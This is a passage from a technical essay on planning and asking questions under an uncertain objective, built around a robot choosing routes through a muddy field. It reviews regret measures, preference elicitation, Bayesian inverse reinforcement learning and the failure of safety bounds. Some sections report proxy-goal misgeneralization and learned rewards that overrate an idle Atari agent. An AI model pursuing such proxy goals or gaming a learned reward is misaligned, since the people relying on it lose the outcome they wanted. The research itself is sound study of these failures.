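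In a pilot on Lavaland, the training drives worked best as a reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. If every route crosses new ground, for example, the robot has no familiar one to choose.

### Regret as a difference and as a ratio

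There are two common ways to measure regret:

difference regret = cost of the route − cost of the candidate's cheapest route

ratio regret = cost of the route ÷ cost of the candidate's cheapest route

A route that is best for a candidate has a difference regret of 0 and a ratio regret of 1. In the muddy field, the cheapest routes cost 60, 110 and 150 under the three candidates, which gives:

| Route | Difference if *w* = 0.5 | Difference if *w* = 2 | Difference if *w* = 12 | Largest difference | Largest ratio |
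|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 10 | 370 | 370 | 3.47 |
| Middle | 35 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.58 |
| Long | 90 | 40 | 0 | 90 | 2.50 |

A planner that minimises the largest regret takes the middle route by either measure. The measures part when the unit or the zero changes.

If the unit is a metre of mud instead of a metre of road, the largest differences become 31 for the short route, 70 for the middle and 180 for the long, so the robot takes the short route. The ratios stay the same, because both costs in each ratio change by the same factor.

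Now suppose the robot has to cross another 100 metres of mud before it reaches the field. Every route gets the same extra mud, so the differences don't change. The largest ratios become 1.27, 1.32 and 1.82, and a planner that uses ratios switches to the short route because of mud it can't avoid.

Difference regret therefore deals with the missing zero, and ratio regret with the missing scale. A designer could deal with both by dividing the difference by the gap between the best and worst routes under that candidate, which also favours the middle route here. But then a terrible route that nobody would take could affect the choice. Ratios also fail when routes are scored by reward, because the best route may be worth zero or less.

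### Minimising the largest regret

The rule of minimising the largest regret is called minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to planners with incomplete information about rewards. They credit the statistician Leonard Savage with suggesting the criterion, though not with endorsing it. With difference regret, the rule is:

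chosen route = the route that minimises maxₖ [ cost of the route under *k* − lowest cost of any route under *k* ]

The argument against worst-case planning is that it produces overly conservative routes. Regret penalises a route under a candidate only if the robot could have done better under that same candidate. For the operator with *w* = 12, the middle route has a cost of 210, but even the best route has a cost of 150. For the operator with *w* = 0.5, the long route has a cost of only 150, but that is 90 more than necessary. The regret rule also guarantees that no other route would have been better than the middle one by more than 60, whichever candidate is true.

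A robot can lower the largest expected regret further by choosing between routes at random. If it takes the middle route 78% of the time and the long one otherwise, the expected regret is about 47 for both *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 12. But when the robot takes the long route, an operator with *w* = 0.5 has a regret of 90, which exceeds the middle route's maximum of 60.

Finding the best route is harder when judging by regret than under the worst-case rule. Regan and Boutilier note that regret can't be split into separate steps, because that would give an imaginary opponent too much power by letting it pick a new reward at every step. Their method keeps a list of challenges, each a possible reward paired with the best behaviour for it. The planner finds the behaviour that does best against the list. A second program then looks for the reward under which that behaviour has the most regret, and adds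 it to the list if the regret is higher than the planner calculated.

In the field example, the list might start with *w* = 0.5, where the short route has no regret. The second program then finds *w* = 12, where the short route has a regret of 370. The best single route for both weights is the middle one, with a maximum regret of 60. The second program can't find a weight that gives the middle route a higher regret, so the search ends.

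The second program is the slow part, because it has to choose the reward and the opponent's behaviour together. Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when the uncertainty is about what the robot's actions will do. For a robot with a short list of routes, the calculation fits in a table like the one above.

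### Objections to regret

A route's regret depends on the other routes on the list, including ones the robot would never take. Suppose someone opens a gravel track across the field. It would cost 100 if *w* = 12, and 400 under the other two candidates, which both include a strong dislike of gravel. Each route's largest regret is now 420 for the short route, 110 for the middle, 90 for the long and 340 for the gravel track. The robot switches from the middle route to the long one because of a track it doesn't use. If it minimized expected cost or worst-case cost instead, adding the track would not change its choice.

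A defender of regret can answer that the track gives an operator with *w* = 12 a better trip to compare hers with, so she has more to complain about. But she doesn't get that trip with either of the other two routes, and it is odd that the track's existence should settle the choice between them.

The same dependence limits what the robot learns about a person. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another set, while a good estimate of the person's weights does. For example, if the largest regret in this field is 60, the robot can't assume the same limit holds in the next field.

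Minimizing regret can also select a route that is bad in absolute terms. If the operator with *w* = 12 would get rid of the robot after any trip that costs her more than 160, she would keep it after the long route but not after the middle one. If every route is disastrous under some candidate, they can all have low regret under that candidate. The designer can prevent this by including staying put as an option, provided the robot is allowed to use it.

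Finally, minimax regret ignores probabilities, just as worst-case planning does. Without the candidate *w* = 12, the short route's largest regret would be 10 and the robot would take it. Adding that candidate makes the robot take the middle route, even if the candidate's probability is one in a million. A planner can reduce the influence of unlikely candidates by using a tail of the regret distribution instead of the largest regret.

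### Using regret to choose training grounds

Recent work has used minimax regret to train systems whose goal is ambiguous. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a mouse that had learned to go to the corner would score almost as well as one that had learned to find the cheese. The researchers call an accidental goal like reaching the corner a proxy goal.

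The usual training method samples mazes from a fixed distribution. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of the mazes, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score may therefore produce that mouse. The regret-based methods let an adversary choose the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill its training with mazes where the two goals require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the mazes.

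In this task, the usual method succeeded only when the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of training mazes. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than the usual method. It estimated the best possible score in each maze from the best score the mouse had achieved there. The mouse seldom reached a high score by chance in this task, so the regret estimates were inaccurate and the adversary chose mazes poorly.

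Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training against the lowest score, instead of the largest regret, can still produce the wrong goal if even the best possible score is low in some mazes. An adversary that seeks the lowest score can pick a maze where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Regret in that maze is zero, because no mouse could do better.

These results support using regret rather than worst-case planning to choose training grounds, but they assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that distinguish the two goals. The designer of a field robot could add mud to the training ground, but someone would still need to tell the robot how bad mud is.

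### What an answer is worth

Asking the operator about mud deals with excess caution directly. If the robot knew *w* before it set off, it would take the short route with probability 0.6, the middle with probability 0.3 and the long with probability 0.1. The expected cost would be

0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.1 × 150 = 84

The middle route's expected cost is 111, so an answer is worth up to 27 even to a planner with no aversion to risk. That 27 is also the route's expected regret, the average amount the robot loses by not knowing the answer. If the robot makes 100 identical trips, the answer is worth up to 2,700, and the operator has to give it only once.

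The question has no value to a worst-case planner. Without an answer, it takes the long route, and its highest possible cost is 150. An answer would not lower that maximum, because the operator might say that *w* = 12. A planner that minimises the largest regret would benefit from asking, because the answer would reduce its largest regret from 60 to 0. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore needs a separate rule for deciding when to ask, and that rule can be based on regret.

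### Questions about a single price

Regan and Boutilier have the planner ask whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number. It picks the midpoint of the range still possible, so either answer halves the range. If *w* could be anything from 0.5 to 12, the first question would be whether a metre of mud is at least as bad as 6.25 metres of road. If the answer is yes, *w* could still be anywhere from 6.25 to 12, but the long route is best for every weight in that range, so the robot can stop asking.

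They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies each range by how often the planner's current behaviour, or the opponent's best reply to it, would collect that reward, so it ignores terrain that neither would cross.

On 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a nearly best behaviour after fewer than 50 questions on average and a provably best one after fewer than 100. By the end it had removed about a third of the total uncertainty, while the simpler method had removed 84% but reduced regret more slowly. This is because the second method asked up to eight questions about a few important rewards and none about most of the others.

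Regan and Boutilier also tested a problem in which a planner divides computing resources between two servers. Questions chosen using regret covered about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards and brought the regret almost to zero after 200 questions. Questions chosen using worst-case planning covered about 68% of the rewards and did worse, even on the worst-case score they were meant to improve.

The answers in these tests came from a program that knew the true rewards and never made a mistake. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and suggest recasting each question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, or asking people to compare whole trips.

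### Asking for help where the planned route could be worst

A robot can also ask the person to show it what to do. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot plans for its most likely objective. It then samples other objectives from the posterior and, for each possible starting point, calculates how much worse its plan would be than the best plan for each sampled objective. From these losses it computes the value at risk, which is the loss that only 5% of the samples exceed. The robot asks for a demonstration at the starting point where the value at risk is highest, and stops asking when it is below a threshold at every starting point.

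The robot in the muddy field would plan to take the short route. That route's possible losses are 0, 10 and 370, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the value at risk is 370 and the robot asks. If *w* = 12 had a probability of only 4%, the value at risk would be 10. A robot with a threshold of 20 would then drive into the mud without asking, even though a loss of 370 would still be possible.

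The threshold is in units of cost, so the designer has to know whether a loss of 20 is large. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best plan, so the designer can set a threshold such as 5%. This is a form of ratio regret, and it has the same weakness when the best plan's value is near zero.

One example shows how these questions differ from questions meant only to reduce uncertainty. On a small coloured grid, both kinds of robot first asked for help in the bottom right corner. The robot that looked for uncertain actions then asked about another cell beside the blue terrain. The robot that looked for large losses asked about yellow terrain instead, because every path from the right had to cross blue, so knowing more about blue wouldn't have changed its route.

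On one grid with barriers, where the robot could start from any cell, a robot that asked at random needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the risk-aware method to bring its worst loss close to zero. In another test, the robot showed a path and a simulated person marked the good and bad parts. A rival method that looked for the most informative path learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose a path, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

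Brown, Cui and Niekum also taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the table and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. Its placements improved faster than with questions chosen at random, and its estimate of the worst placement error stayed above the true worst error. They generated the demonstrations by computer and used a real robot arm only to check the learned weights.

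### Asking about the two routes that disagree most

Choosing between two routes is easier for most people than pricing mud or giving a demonstration. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) look for the pair of routes that would be the worst substitutes for each other. Each route in the pair is the best one for some set of weights. The score for a pair is:

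score = P(weights A) × P(weights B) × (ratio regret of route A under weights B + ratio regret of route B under weights A)

The short and long routes across the field have the largest mutual regret, at 3.47 + 2.50 = 5.97. The short and middle routes have only 2.67. But after multiplying by the probabilities, the short and middle routes score 0.48 and the short and long routes 0.36, so the robot asks about the short and middle routes. This is partly because a ratio of 1, which means no regret, still adds to the score. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would give the short and long routes the higher score.

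If the operator always chooses the route that is better for her, asking her to choose between the short and long routes lowers the expected cost from 111 to 87, and asking her to choose between the short and middle routes lowers it to 90. Knowing *w* exactly would lower it only a little further, to 84.

People sometimes pick the wrong route, so the method assumes that a person chooses the lower-cost one with probability 0.85, however close the two are in cost. At that reliability, asking about the short and long routes would lower the expected cost only to about 100. The robot uses regret to choose its questions, but after the last one it plans the final route in the ordinary way, using the mean of the weights given all the answers.

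Wilde, Kulić and Smith compared their method with one that picks the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the weights. They ran 200 simulated trials of 10 questions each in three settings. In the first, a car drives on a three-lane road beside another vehicle, and the robot must learn four weights. The second adds features such as acceleration and distance travelled. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a building where a user has marked 18 areas as good or bad for robot traffic. It must learn a weight for each area and one for travel time.

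Error here means how much more the learned route costs the user than her best route, as a fraction of the best route's cost:

| Setting | Questions chosen by regret | Questions chosen by information about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 features | Faster between questions 2 and 8 | Slightly better after the last 2 questions |
| Car, more features | Average and median error near 0 after 8 questions | Median error about 0.05 after 10 questions |
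| Mobile robot, 19 features | Nearly all trials solved after 5 questions; average error about 0.05 | Median error 0 after 8 questions; average error about 0.15 |

In the mobile-robot test, the two methods estimated the weights equally badly. The regret method still found good routes, because many different weights lead to the same route and it didn't ask questions just to tell those weights apart. Its questions were also easier in the case with four features, where the simulated user had a 94% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 84% for the other method. In the mobile-robot test, the chance was 99% for both methods.

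The comparison somewhat favours regret, because the error is the same kind of ratio that the method uses to choose its questions. But this error measure is closer to what a user would notice than an error in the weights.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith also checked whether a low error on one trip predicted a low error on others. It did for the four-feature car, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. Neither error was predictive for the mobile robot. Each of its features describes one area of the building, so learning about the areas on one route gave the robot too little information about the areas on another.

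All the users were simulated. Their answers followed a model in which mistakes become rarer as the difference between the routes grows. Their weights were random, so some preferred a car that didn't follow the road. Wilde, Kulić and Smith left a study with real users to future work.

### What happened when people answered

The same group had tested an earlier method with real users. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated industrial site. The rules could be roads, areas to avoid and speed limits, and each participant drew 21 on average. The robot began by assuming that it should break a rule only when it had no alternative, which amounts to planning with the highest possible weight on every rule.

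The robot then offered each participant up to 20 choices between its current best path and an alternative. The screen showed how long each path would take and which rules it would break, if any. Of the 31 participants, 30 accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. For 62% of the trips they saw, they preferred a different path to the one that followed their rules most strictly.

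With the participants' original rules, trips took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules. After the questions, this fell to 1.55 times. The participants whose rules had slowed the robot most gained the most, and their final rules were more alike in their effect on travel time.

The study is good evidence that people initially ask for more caution than they want once they see how much travel time it adds. It doesn't test regret as a way of choosing questions, because the robot asked about the trip on which the alternative differed most in travel time, and no comparison group was asked other questions. Shorter trips were also likely because the robot started by assuming that the rules were as strict as possible, so answers could only loosen them. Of the 31 participants, 24 came from an engineering faculty, so other operators might react differently to a list of broken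 rules.

### Asking before crossing unfamiliar ground

*AnyTraverse* (2025) describes an off-road system that calls a human operator when it has low confidence that it can cross the ground ahead, or when the scene doesn't resemble anything it has encountered before. On recorded off-road drives, it called less often as it became familiar with its surroundings. The system also ran on a four-legged robot and a wheeled rover.

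This trigger is simpler than regret, because the robot doesn't need a posterior over what the operator wants. But it can lead to unnecessary questions. If every route crosses the same strange gravel, the operator's opinion of gravel won't change the route, though it might still affect whether the robot should go at all. The trigger can also miss useful questions about familiar ground, because the field robot may have seen a lot of mud without learning how much the operator minds it.

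*Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) describes an easier way for the operator to answer. She clicks on two patches of ground in a camera image and sets how strongly she prefers one to the other, and the system changes its costmap without retraining. She can do this during a mission, for instance when a delivery robot struggles in tall grass. The strength of her preference gives the robot information that a choice between two routes would not, though operators may use the scale differently. She still has to notice that something needs correcting, so a robot using this system in the muddy field would need a rule, such as one based on regret, for deciding when to ask.

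## Whether the robot's uncertainty covers what it has not seen

A robot that uses regret to decide when to ask questions will not ask about mud if every candidate objective gives mud a low weight. Suppose the robot in the muddy field considers only the weights 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The short route has the lowest cost under all three, so it has no regret, and the robot chooses it whether it plans for the mean, the tail or the worst case. If the operator's true weight is 12, the robot drives through 40 metres of mud without asking, at a cost of 520 instead of 150.

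The planning rules can't correct this, because all of them, including Brown and colleagues' BROIL, take the candidates as given. How well they protect the operator therefore depends on how the robot obtained the candidates. Common methods are using a fixed grid of weights, sampling weights at random, or training several neural networks.

### A fixed grid of weights

With a grid, the designer picks a few possible values for each terrain's weight, and the robot computes the probability of every combination. Ellis and colleagues did this in their simulated village because a continuous posterior takes more computation and would have made their measure of uncertainty hard to interpret. But the computation for a grid grows quickly with the number of terrains, and their 64 combinations for three terrains would become more than a million for ten.

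The designer also decides where the grid ends. Ellis and colleagues advise using at least as many values as there are terrains, and a wider or uneven spacing if the robot has to represent a preference such as water being ten times worse than grass. If the grid stops at five times worse, the robot can't learn that preference however many drives it watches. One of their priors gives zero probability to combinations that weight every terrain equally, since any driving fits those equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so their probability stays at zero, and the robot could never conclude that an operator only wants the shortest route.

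The range matters most for terrain that was missing from the training ground. If nobody drove near mud, the observed drives are equally likely whatever the weight of mud. Writing *L* for that shared likelihood, Bayes' rule gives

P(*w* | drives) = *L* × P(*w*) ÷ Σ [*L* × P(*w*′)] = P(*w*)

because *L* cancels and the prior probabilities add up to 1. If the designer gives three values equal probability, her choice of values decides the route:

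| Values for mud | Mean objective | Smallest maximum regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Short | Short | Short |
| 0.5, 2, 12 | Middle | Middle | Long |
| 0.5, 2, 50 | Long | Long | Long |

Changing the grid affects the route at least as much as changing the planning rule. Ellis and colleagues give very uncertain terrain the lowest reward in the grid, so how strongly their robot avoids mud depends on that value. Drives on grass could shift the estimate for mud if the prior links the two weights, such as by assuming that people who avoid grass also avoid mud, but the designer has to supply that link too. No range of weights helps if the robot has no feature that distinguishes mud from dirt, as in the Lavaland tests without a lava detector.

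### Sampling objectives with Bayesian IRL

As Brown and Niekum (2017) explain in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a distribution by taking a random walk through it. The method therefore doesn't need a grid. The robot starts with one set of weights and considers a nearby one. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, the robot switches to them. If they have a lower one, it switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one, and otherwise keeps its current weights.

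At the strip of mud, *w* = 0.5 had a posterior probability of 0.6 and *w* = 12 had 0.1, so when the robot considers switching from 0.5 to 12, it does so one time in six. Over many steps, the share spent at each candidate value approaches that value's posterior probability.

To compare two candidates, the robot has to know how likely the person's actions would be under each. Written for costs, the usual model is

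P(action) = exp(−*c* × cost of the action) ÷ Σ exp(−*c* × cost of each possible action)

The cost of an action is the lowest total cost of the trip if the person starts with that action. The confidence parameter *c* sets how reliably she is assumed to choose well. Each step of the walk therefore requires solving another planning problem, which is quick on a small grid because the robot can start from the previous solution. For video games, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) puts the time for a single sample at more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

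Any small set of samples can miss unlikely weights, and a random walk usually raises that risk because its successive steps are similar. A longer walk reduces the risk, but it still visits only weights that the prior allows.

### Treating similar drives as independent

A robot can also become too confident by counting the same evidence more than once. Ellis and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of all the drives, which is correct only if the drives are independent given the objective.

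Suppose the only candidates are *w* = 2 and *w* = 12, with equal prior probabilities. The driver at the strip of mud crosses 45% of the time if *w* = 2 and 15% of the time if *w* = 12, so each crossing triples the odds in favor of *w* = 2. After one crossing, the probability of *w* = 12 falls from 50% to 25%. After ten independent crossings, the odds in favor of *w* = 2 are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, and the probability of *w* = 12 is 0.0017%.

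But she may have made all ten crossings on one afternoon when she was late. They would then have a single cause and give little more evidence than one crossing, so the right probability of *w* = 12 would be close to 25%, almost 15,000 times the robot's figure of 0.0017%. A CVaR planner with a 10% tail would take the long route if it used 25%, but it takes the middle route if it uses the robot's figure. Worst-case planning may not help either, because 2,000 samples from the overconfident posterior have only about a 3% chance of including *w* = 12.

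The designer could raise the combined likelihood to the power 1/10, which makes ten drives count as one. But to pick the right power, she would have to know how much the reasons for the drives overlapped.

### How reliable the robot assumes the person to be

The parameter *c* works like β in inverse reward design, so the robot learns nothing from the person at *c* = 0 and trusts her choices almost completely at a very high *c*. The table applies the formula to one crossing of the strip, where crossing costs 10*w* and going round costs 15, with equal priors for the three candidates. The last two columns give the route that the robot would then take across the field:

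| *c* | P(*w* = 0.5) | P(*w* = 2) | P(*w* = 12) | Mean objective | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Middle | Long |
| 0.01 | 41% | 38% | 20% | Middle | Long |
| 0.02 | 48% | 42% | 10% | Middle | Long |
| 0.1 | 66% | 34% | 0.0025% | Short | Middle |

At *c* = 0.1, one careless crossing is enough to convince the robot that the driver doesn't loathe mud. If *c* is too low, the robot learns slowly and takes detours or asks questions it could have avoided.

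Brown and Niekum tested the effect in 200 random grid worlds with a demonstrator who acted at random on 20% of steps. The robot used its posterior to calculate an upper limit on how much worse its plan might be than the best one. With *c* above 1 and up to 10, the limit was usually high enough. With *c* = 50, it was often too low, because the robot treated the random moves as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so a designer who used one of those values for an ordinary driver could get a posterior that is much too narrow.

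More demonstrations may not fix a wrong *c*. In 100 small grid worlds, Brown, Coleman and colleagues set *c* to 50, which assumes a near-perfect driver, and gave Bayesian IRL random demonstrations. The average loss was 3.5 with two demonstrations and 3.2 with 30. With 30 optimal demonstrations, the same method reduced the loss to 0.006. A method that received the random demonstrations and a ranking of them did equally well, so the demonstrations contained enough information, but the assumption of a near-perfect driver kept Bayesian IRL from using it.

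The robot could try to learn *c* as well. Brown and Niekum point to a method that estimates it from many demonstrations of differing quality, but they leave open whether this would work with a few of similar quality. A deeper obstacle is that a driver who crosses mud may like it, or she may dislike it and choose badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't reliably tell these explanations apart if it infers the objective and the behaviour model together from one stream of behaviour and favours the simplest combination.

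### When the model of the person is wrong

Some errors in the behaviour model do no harm if the robot has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong confidence parameter is one of them. It scales all the weights equally, so the learned objective still ranks every way of driving correctly. If the robot only needs to find the best route, it can also use the standard noisy-choice model to learn from any demonstrator who takes the best action most often and each of the others occasionally. No error is harmless in a model that assumes perfect choices.

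This is compatible with Brown and Niekum's result because the proof assumes that the robot knows how the person would behave everywhere, including on mud. When the robot has seen only a few drives, *c* determines the width of the posterior, which a cautious planner depends on.

Other errors remain harmful even with unlimited data. The robot needs to know how much the person discounts the later parts of a trip. A driver who thinks mainly about the next few minutes may take a smooth road that leads into mud, and a robot that assumes she weighed the whole trip will conclude that she doesn't mind mud. The robot also needs an accurate model of the vehicle, or it may mistake a skid into the mud for a choice. Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot is wrong about either the discounting or the vehicle, the best route under the learned objective isn't guaranteed to be the best under the person's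 true objective. They note that this result may not hold when the designer restricts the possible objectives, so a robot that learns only a few terrain weights could be less vulnerable to these errors.

Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the learned objective. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct discount or vehicle model to give nearly correct behaviour. They measure errors in the objective by comparing how two objectives rank ways of driving, because the difference between weights can mislead. For example, mud weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal, but one makes the robot avoid mud and the other makes it seek mud out.

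The result shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens with real drivers. Skalse and Abate's longer paper reports an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. Such an error could shift every candidate objective in the same direction, so even the tail of the posterior, which a cautious planner relies on, may not cover the true objective.

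### Bounds on the robot's own loss

Brown and Niekum's limit on the robot's loss is the value at risk of its regret, the measure Brown, Cui and Niekum's robot used to decide when to ask for a demonstration. To allow for the limited number of samples, the robot uses a slightly larger sampled regret. With 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, it would use the 1,916th smallest instead of the 1,900th.

The test used 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight terrains. The bound fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of trials. An older theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire gave 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

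The conditions suited the method because the robot knew all eight terrains, the demonstrator chose perfectly, and the true weights came from the range that the prior covered. The 98% therefore shows that the sampling worked, but not that the bound would hold for an objective the designer hadn't anticipated.

A simulated highway gave a more practical comparison. The robot saw one demonstration, 100 steps long, of a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything. It then had to rank three ways of driving:

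| Way of driving | Average collisions | Bound from sampled objectives | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The sampled objectives ranked the drivers correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last because she used the lanes in different proportions from the demonstrator, and some possible objective penalises that heavily. The demonstration made such an objective very unlikely, but the bound doesn't take probability into account.

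### Faster sampling from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Coleman and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from pairs of demonstrations in which one ranks above the other. The likelihood of a ranking depends only on the two total rewards:

P(A ranks above B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

A neural network learns to summarise each video-game image as 64 numbers. The method then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those numbers. The totals of those numbers for each demonstration never change, so testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, the method drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

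They tested it on five Atari games with the score hidden. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the true scores supplied the rankings. They then checked whether the samples would expose an agent that does nothing at all. In some games such an agent survives for a very long time, so a learned reward that pays a little for every step gives it a high total. The table compares it with a competent agent trained on the real score. High numbers are good here, and the bound is the 5th percentile of the predicted returns:

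| Game | Competent agent: mean | Competent agent: bound | Idle agent: mean | Idle agent: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

The idle agent scored 0 in every game. It looked better than the competent agent by the mean in three of them, but the bound reversed this in Beam Rider and Breakout. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled objectives gave it too high a total, so looking at the tail didn't help. The prior may have contributed to this, because it excluded any objective that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total, which could favour rewards for simply surviving. Adding one idle run to the ranked demonstrations lowered the idle agent's bound to −578.2.

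The bound was also misleadingly low for a good agent. In Breakout, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 401, but its bound was −370.2, far below the idle agent's. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the samples included objectives that penalised the trained agent's unfamiliar way of playing. After the researchers added one ranked run from each agent, the bounds became 289.1 for the good agent and −13.5 for the idle one.

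In another test, over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the learned reward had a bound of 38.1 but scored only 649, while an agent trained on the real score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135. An agent that searches for high predicted reward can end up where most of the candidate rewards are wrong in the same way, so the bound can be highest where it is least reliable. This matters for any planner that optimises against its own samples.

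### Ensembles of neural networks

Sampling every weight in a large network is often impractical. A designer can instead train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The networks usually learn from the same demonstrations, so they can share an error. If they have all learned to assign a high reward to flat brown ground, and the demonstrations included no mud, they may all assign a high reward to mud too, with little disagreement.

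Brown, Coleman and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks on the Atari games. On average, it rated the idle agent lowest in all five games, including Seaquest. But in Breakout it also rated the agent that scored 401 far below one that scored 1.8. For the agents with the longest games, its predictions fell by roughly 0.4 for each extra step, whether the agent played well or did nothing. The ensemble had apparently learned to penalise long games, which would explain why it rated the idle agent lowest there. Five networks also give little information about a 5% tail, since each one makes up 20% of the ensemble.

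Dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, randomly switches off parts of a single network and records how much the prediction changes. In Breakout and Seaquest, it gave the idle agent the highest bound of all the agents tested.

### Whether an imperfect spread is better than none

A defender of cautious planning can reply that a single estimate has all these blind spots and more, because it gives every other objective zero probability. The Atari results partly support this. Compared with the mean, the bound corrected the ranking of the idle and competent agents in two games and left a correct ranking alone in two. In one game both were wrong. The bound also produced the false alarm in Breakout. Javed and colleagues' robot arm is another favourable case, since it mostly stayed out of the unknown region. But its candidate objectives included negative weights for that region. If the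 weights had ranged only from 0 to 1, the robot would have had no reason to stay out.

The reply is weaker if people trust the bound too much. An operator may watch a robot that she knows is working from one guess, but stop watching if it reports 95% confidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk covers the posterior quickly and the rankings are accurate.

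The researchers corrected both the Seaquest and the Breakout errors with one or two more ranked runs, which suggests treating a wide spread among the samples as a reason to ask for more evidence. That would have worked in Breakout, where the samples disagreed about the good agent. But in Seaquest nearly all of them overrated the idle agent, and the researchers found the error only because they already suspected that the learned reward might be too high for an agent that did nothing. For the field robot, someone would similarly have to notice that the training ground had no mud, and then give mud a wide range of weights or ask the operator about it before the first trip.

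## Evidence from vehicles on rough ground

A test drive can show how much time and distance a cautious route adds, and whether caution keeps a vehicle out of trouble when its map contains errors. To isolate the effect of caution, an experimenter would plan routes from the same learned costs with and without a cautious rule, and repeat the drives often enough to rule out luck. Two studies on a real all-terrain vehicle made this comparison, but they report only one drive per setting. A study in simulation repeated its drives, but its cautious rule never took effect.

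### A simulated robot that had never seen mud

The simulation study is the one by Ellis and colleagues, whose robot learned from drives on asphalt in a village. Their rule decides separately for each terrain whether to be cautious. It first measures how evenly the posterior is spread over the *n* weights that the terrain could have:

uncertainty = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ ÷ log *n*

Each terrain has an uncertainty score from 0 to 1, and mud's was 0.981. The designer also picks a small number ε. If a terrain's uncertainty is at least 1 − ε, the costmap uses the worst weight on the grid. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean.

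In the muddy field, the uncertainty about *w* is 0.82. With ε = 0.01 the threshold is 0.99, so the robot uses the mean of 2.1 and takes the middle route. With ε = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the robot uses the worst case of 12 and takes the long route. No setting of ε makes the robot use a value between the mean and the worst case. The uncertainty also depends only on the probabilities of the candidate values, so it would still be 0.82 if *w* = 12 were replaced by *w* = 1,200.

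Ellis and colleagues fitted three sets of weights to the same drives. Two came from their Bayesian method, once with a nearly uniform prior and once with an informed prior that can favour some terrains over others. The third came from maximum entropy IRL. A simulated Warthog, a large wheeled robot, then drove three new routes in parts of the village that had mud. It drove each route five times with each set of weights. High weights are good here:

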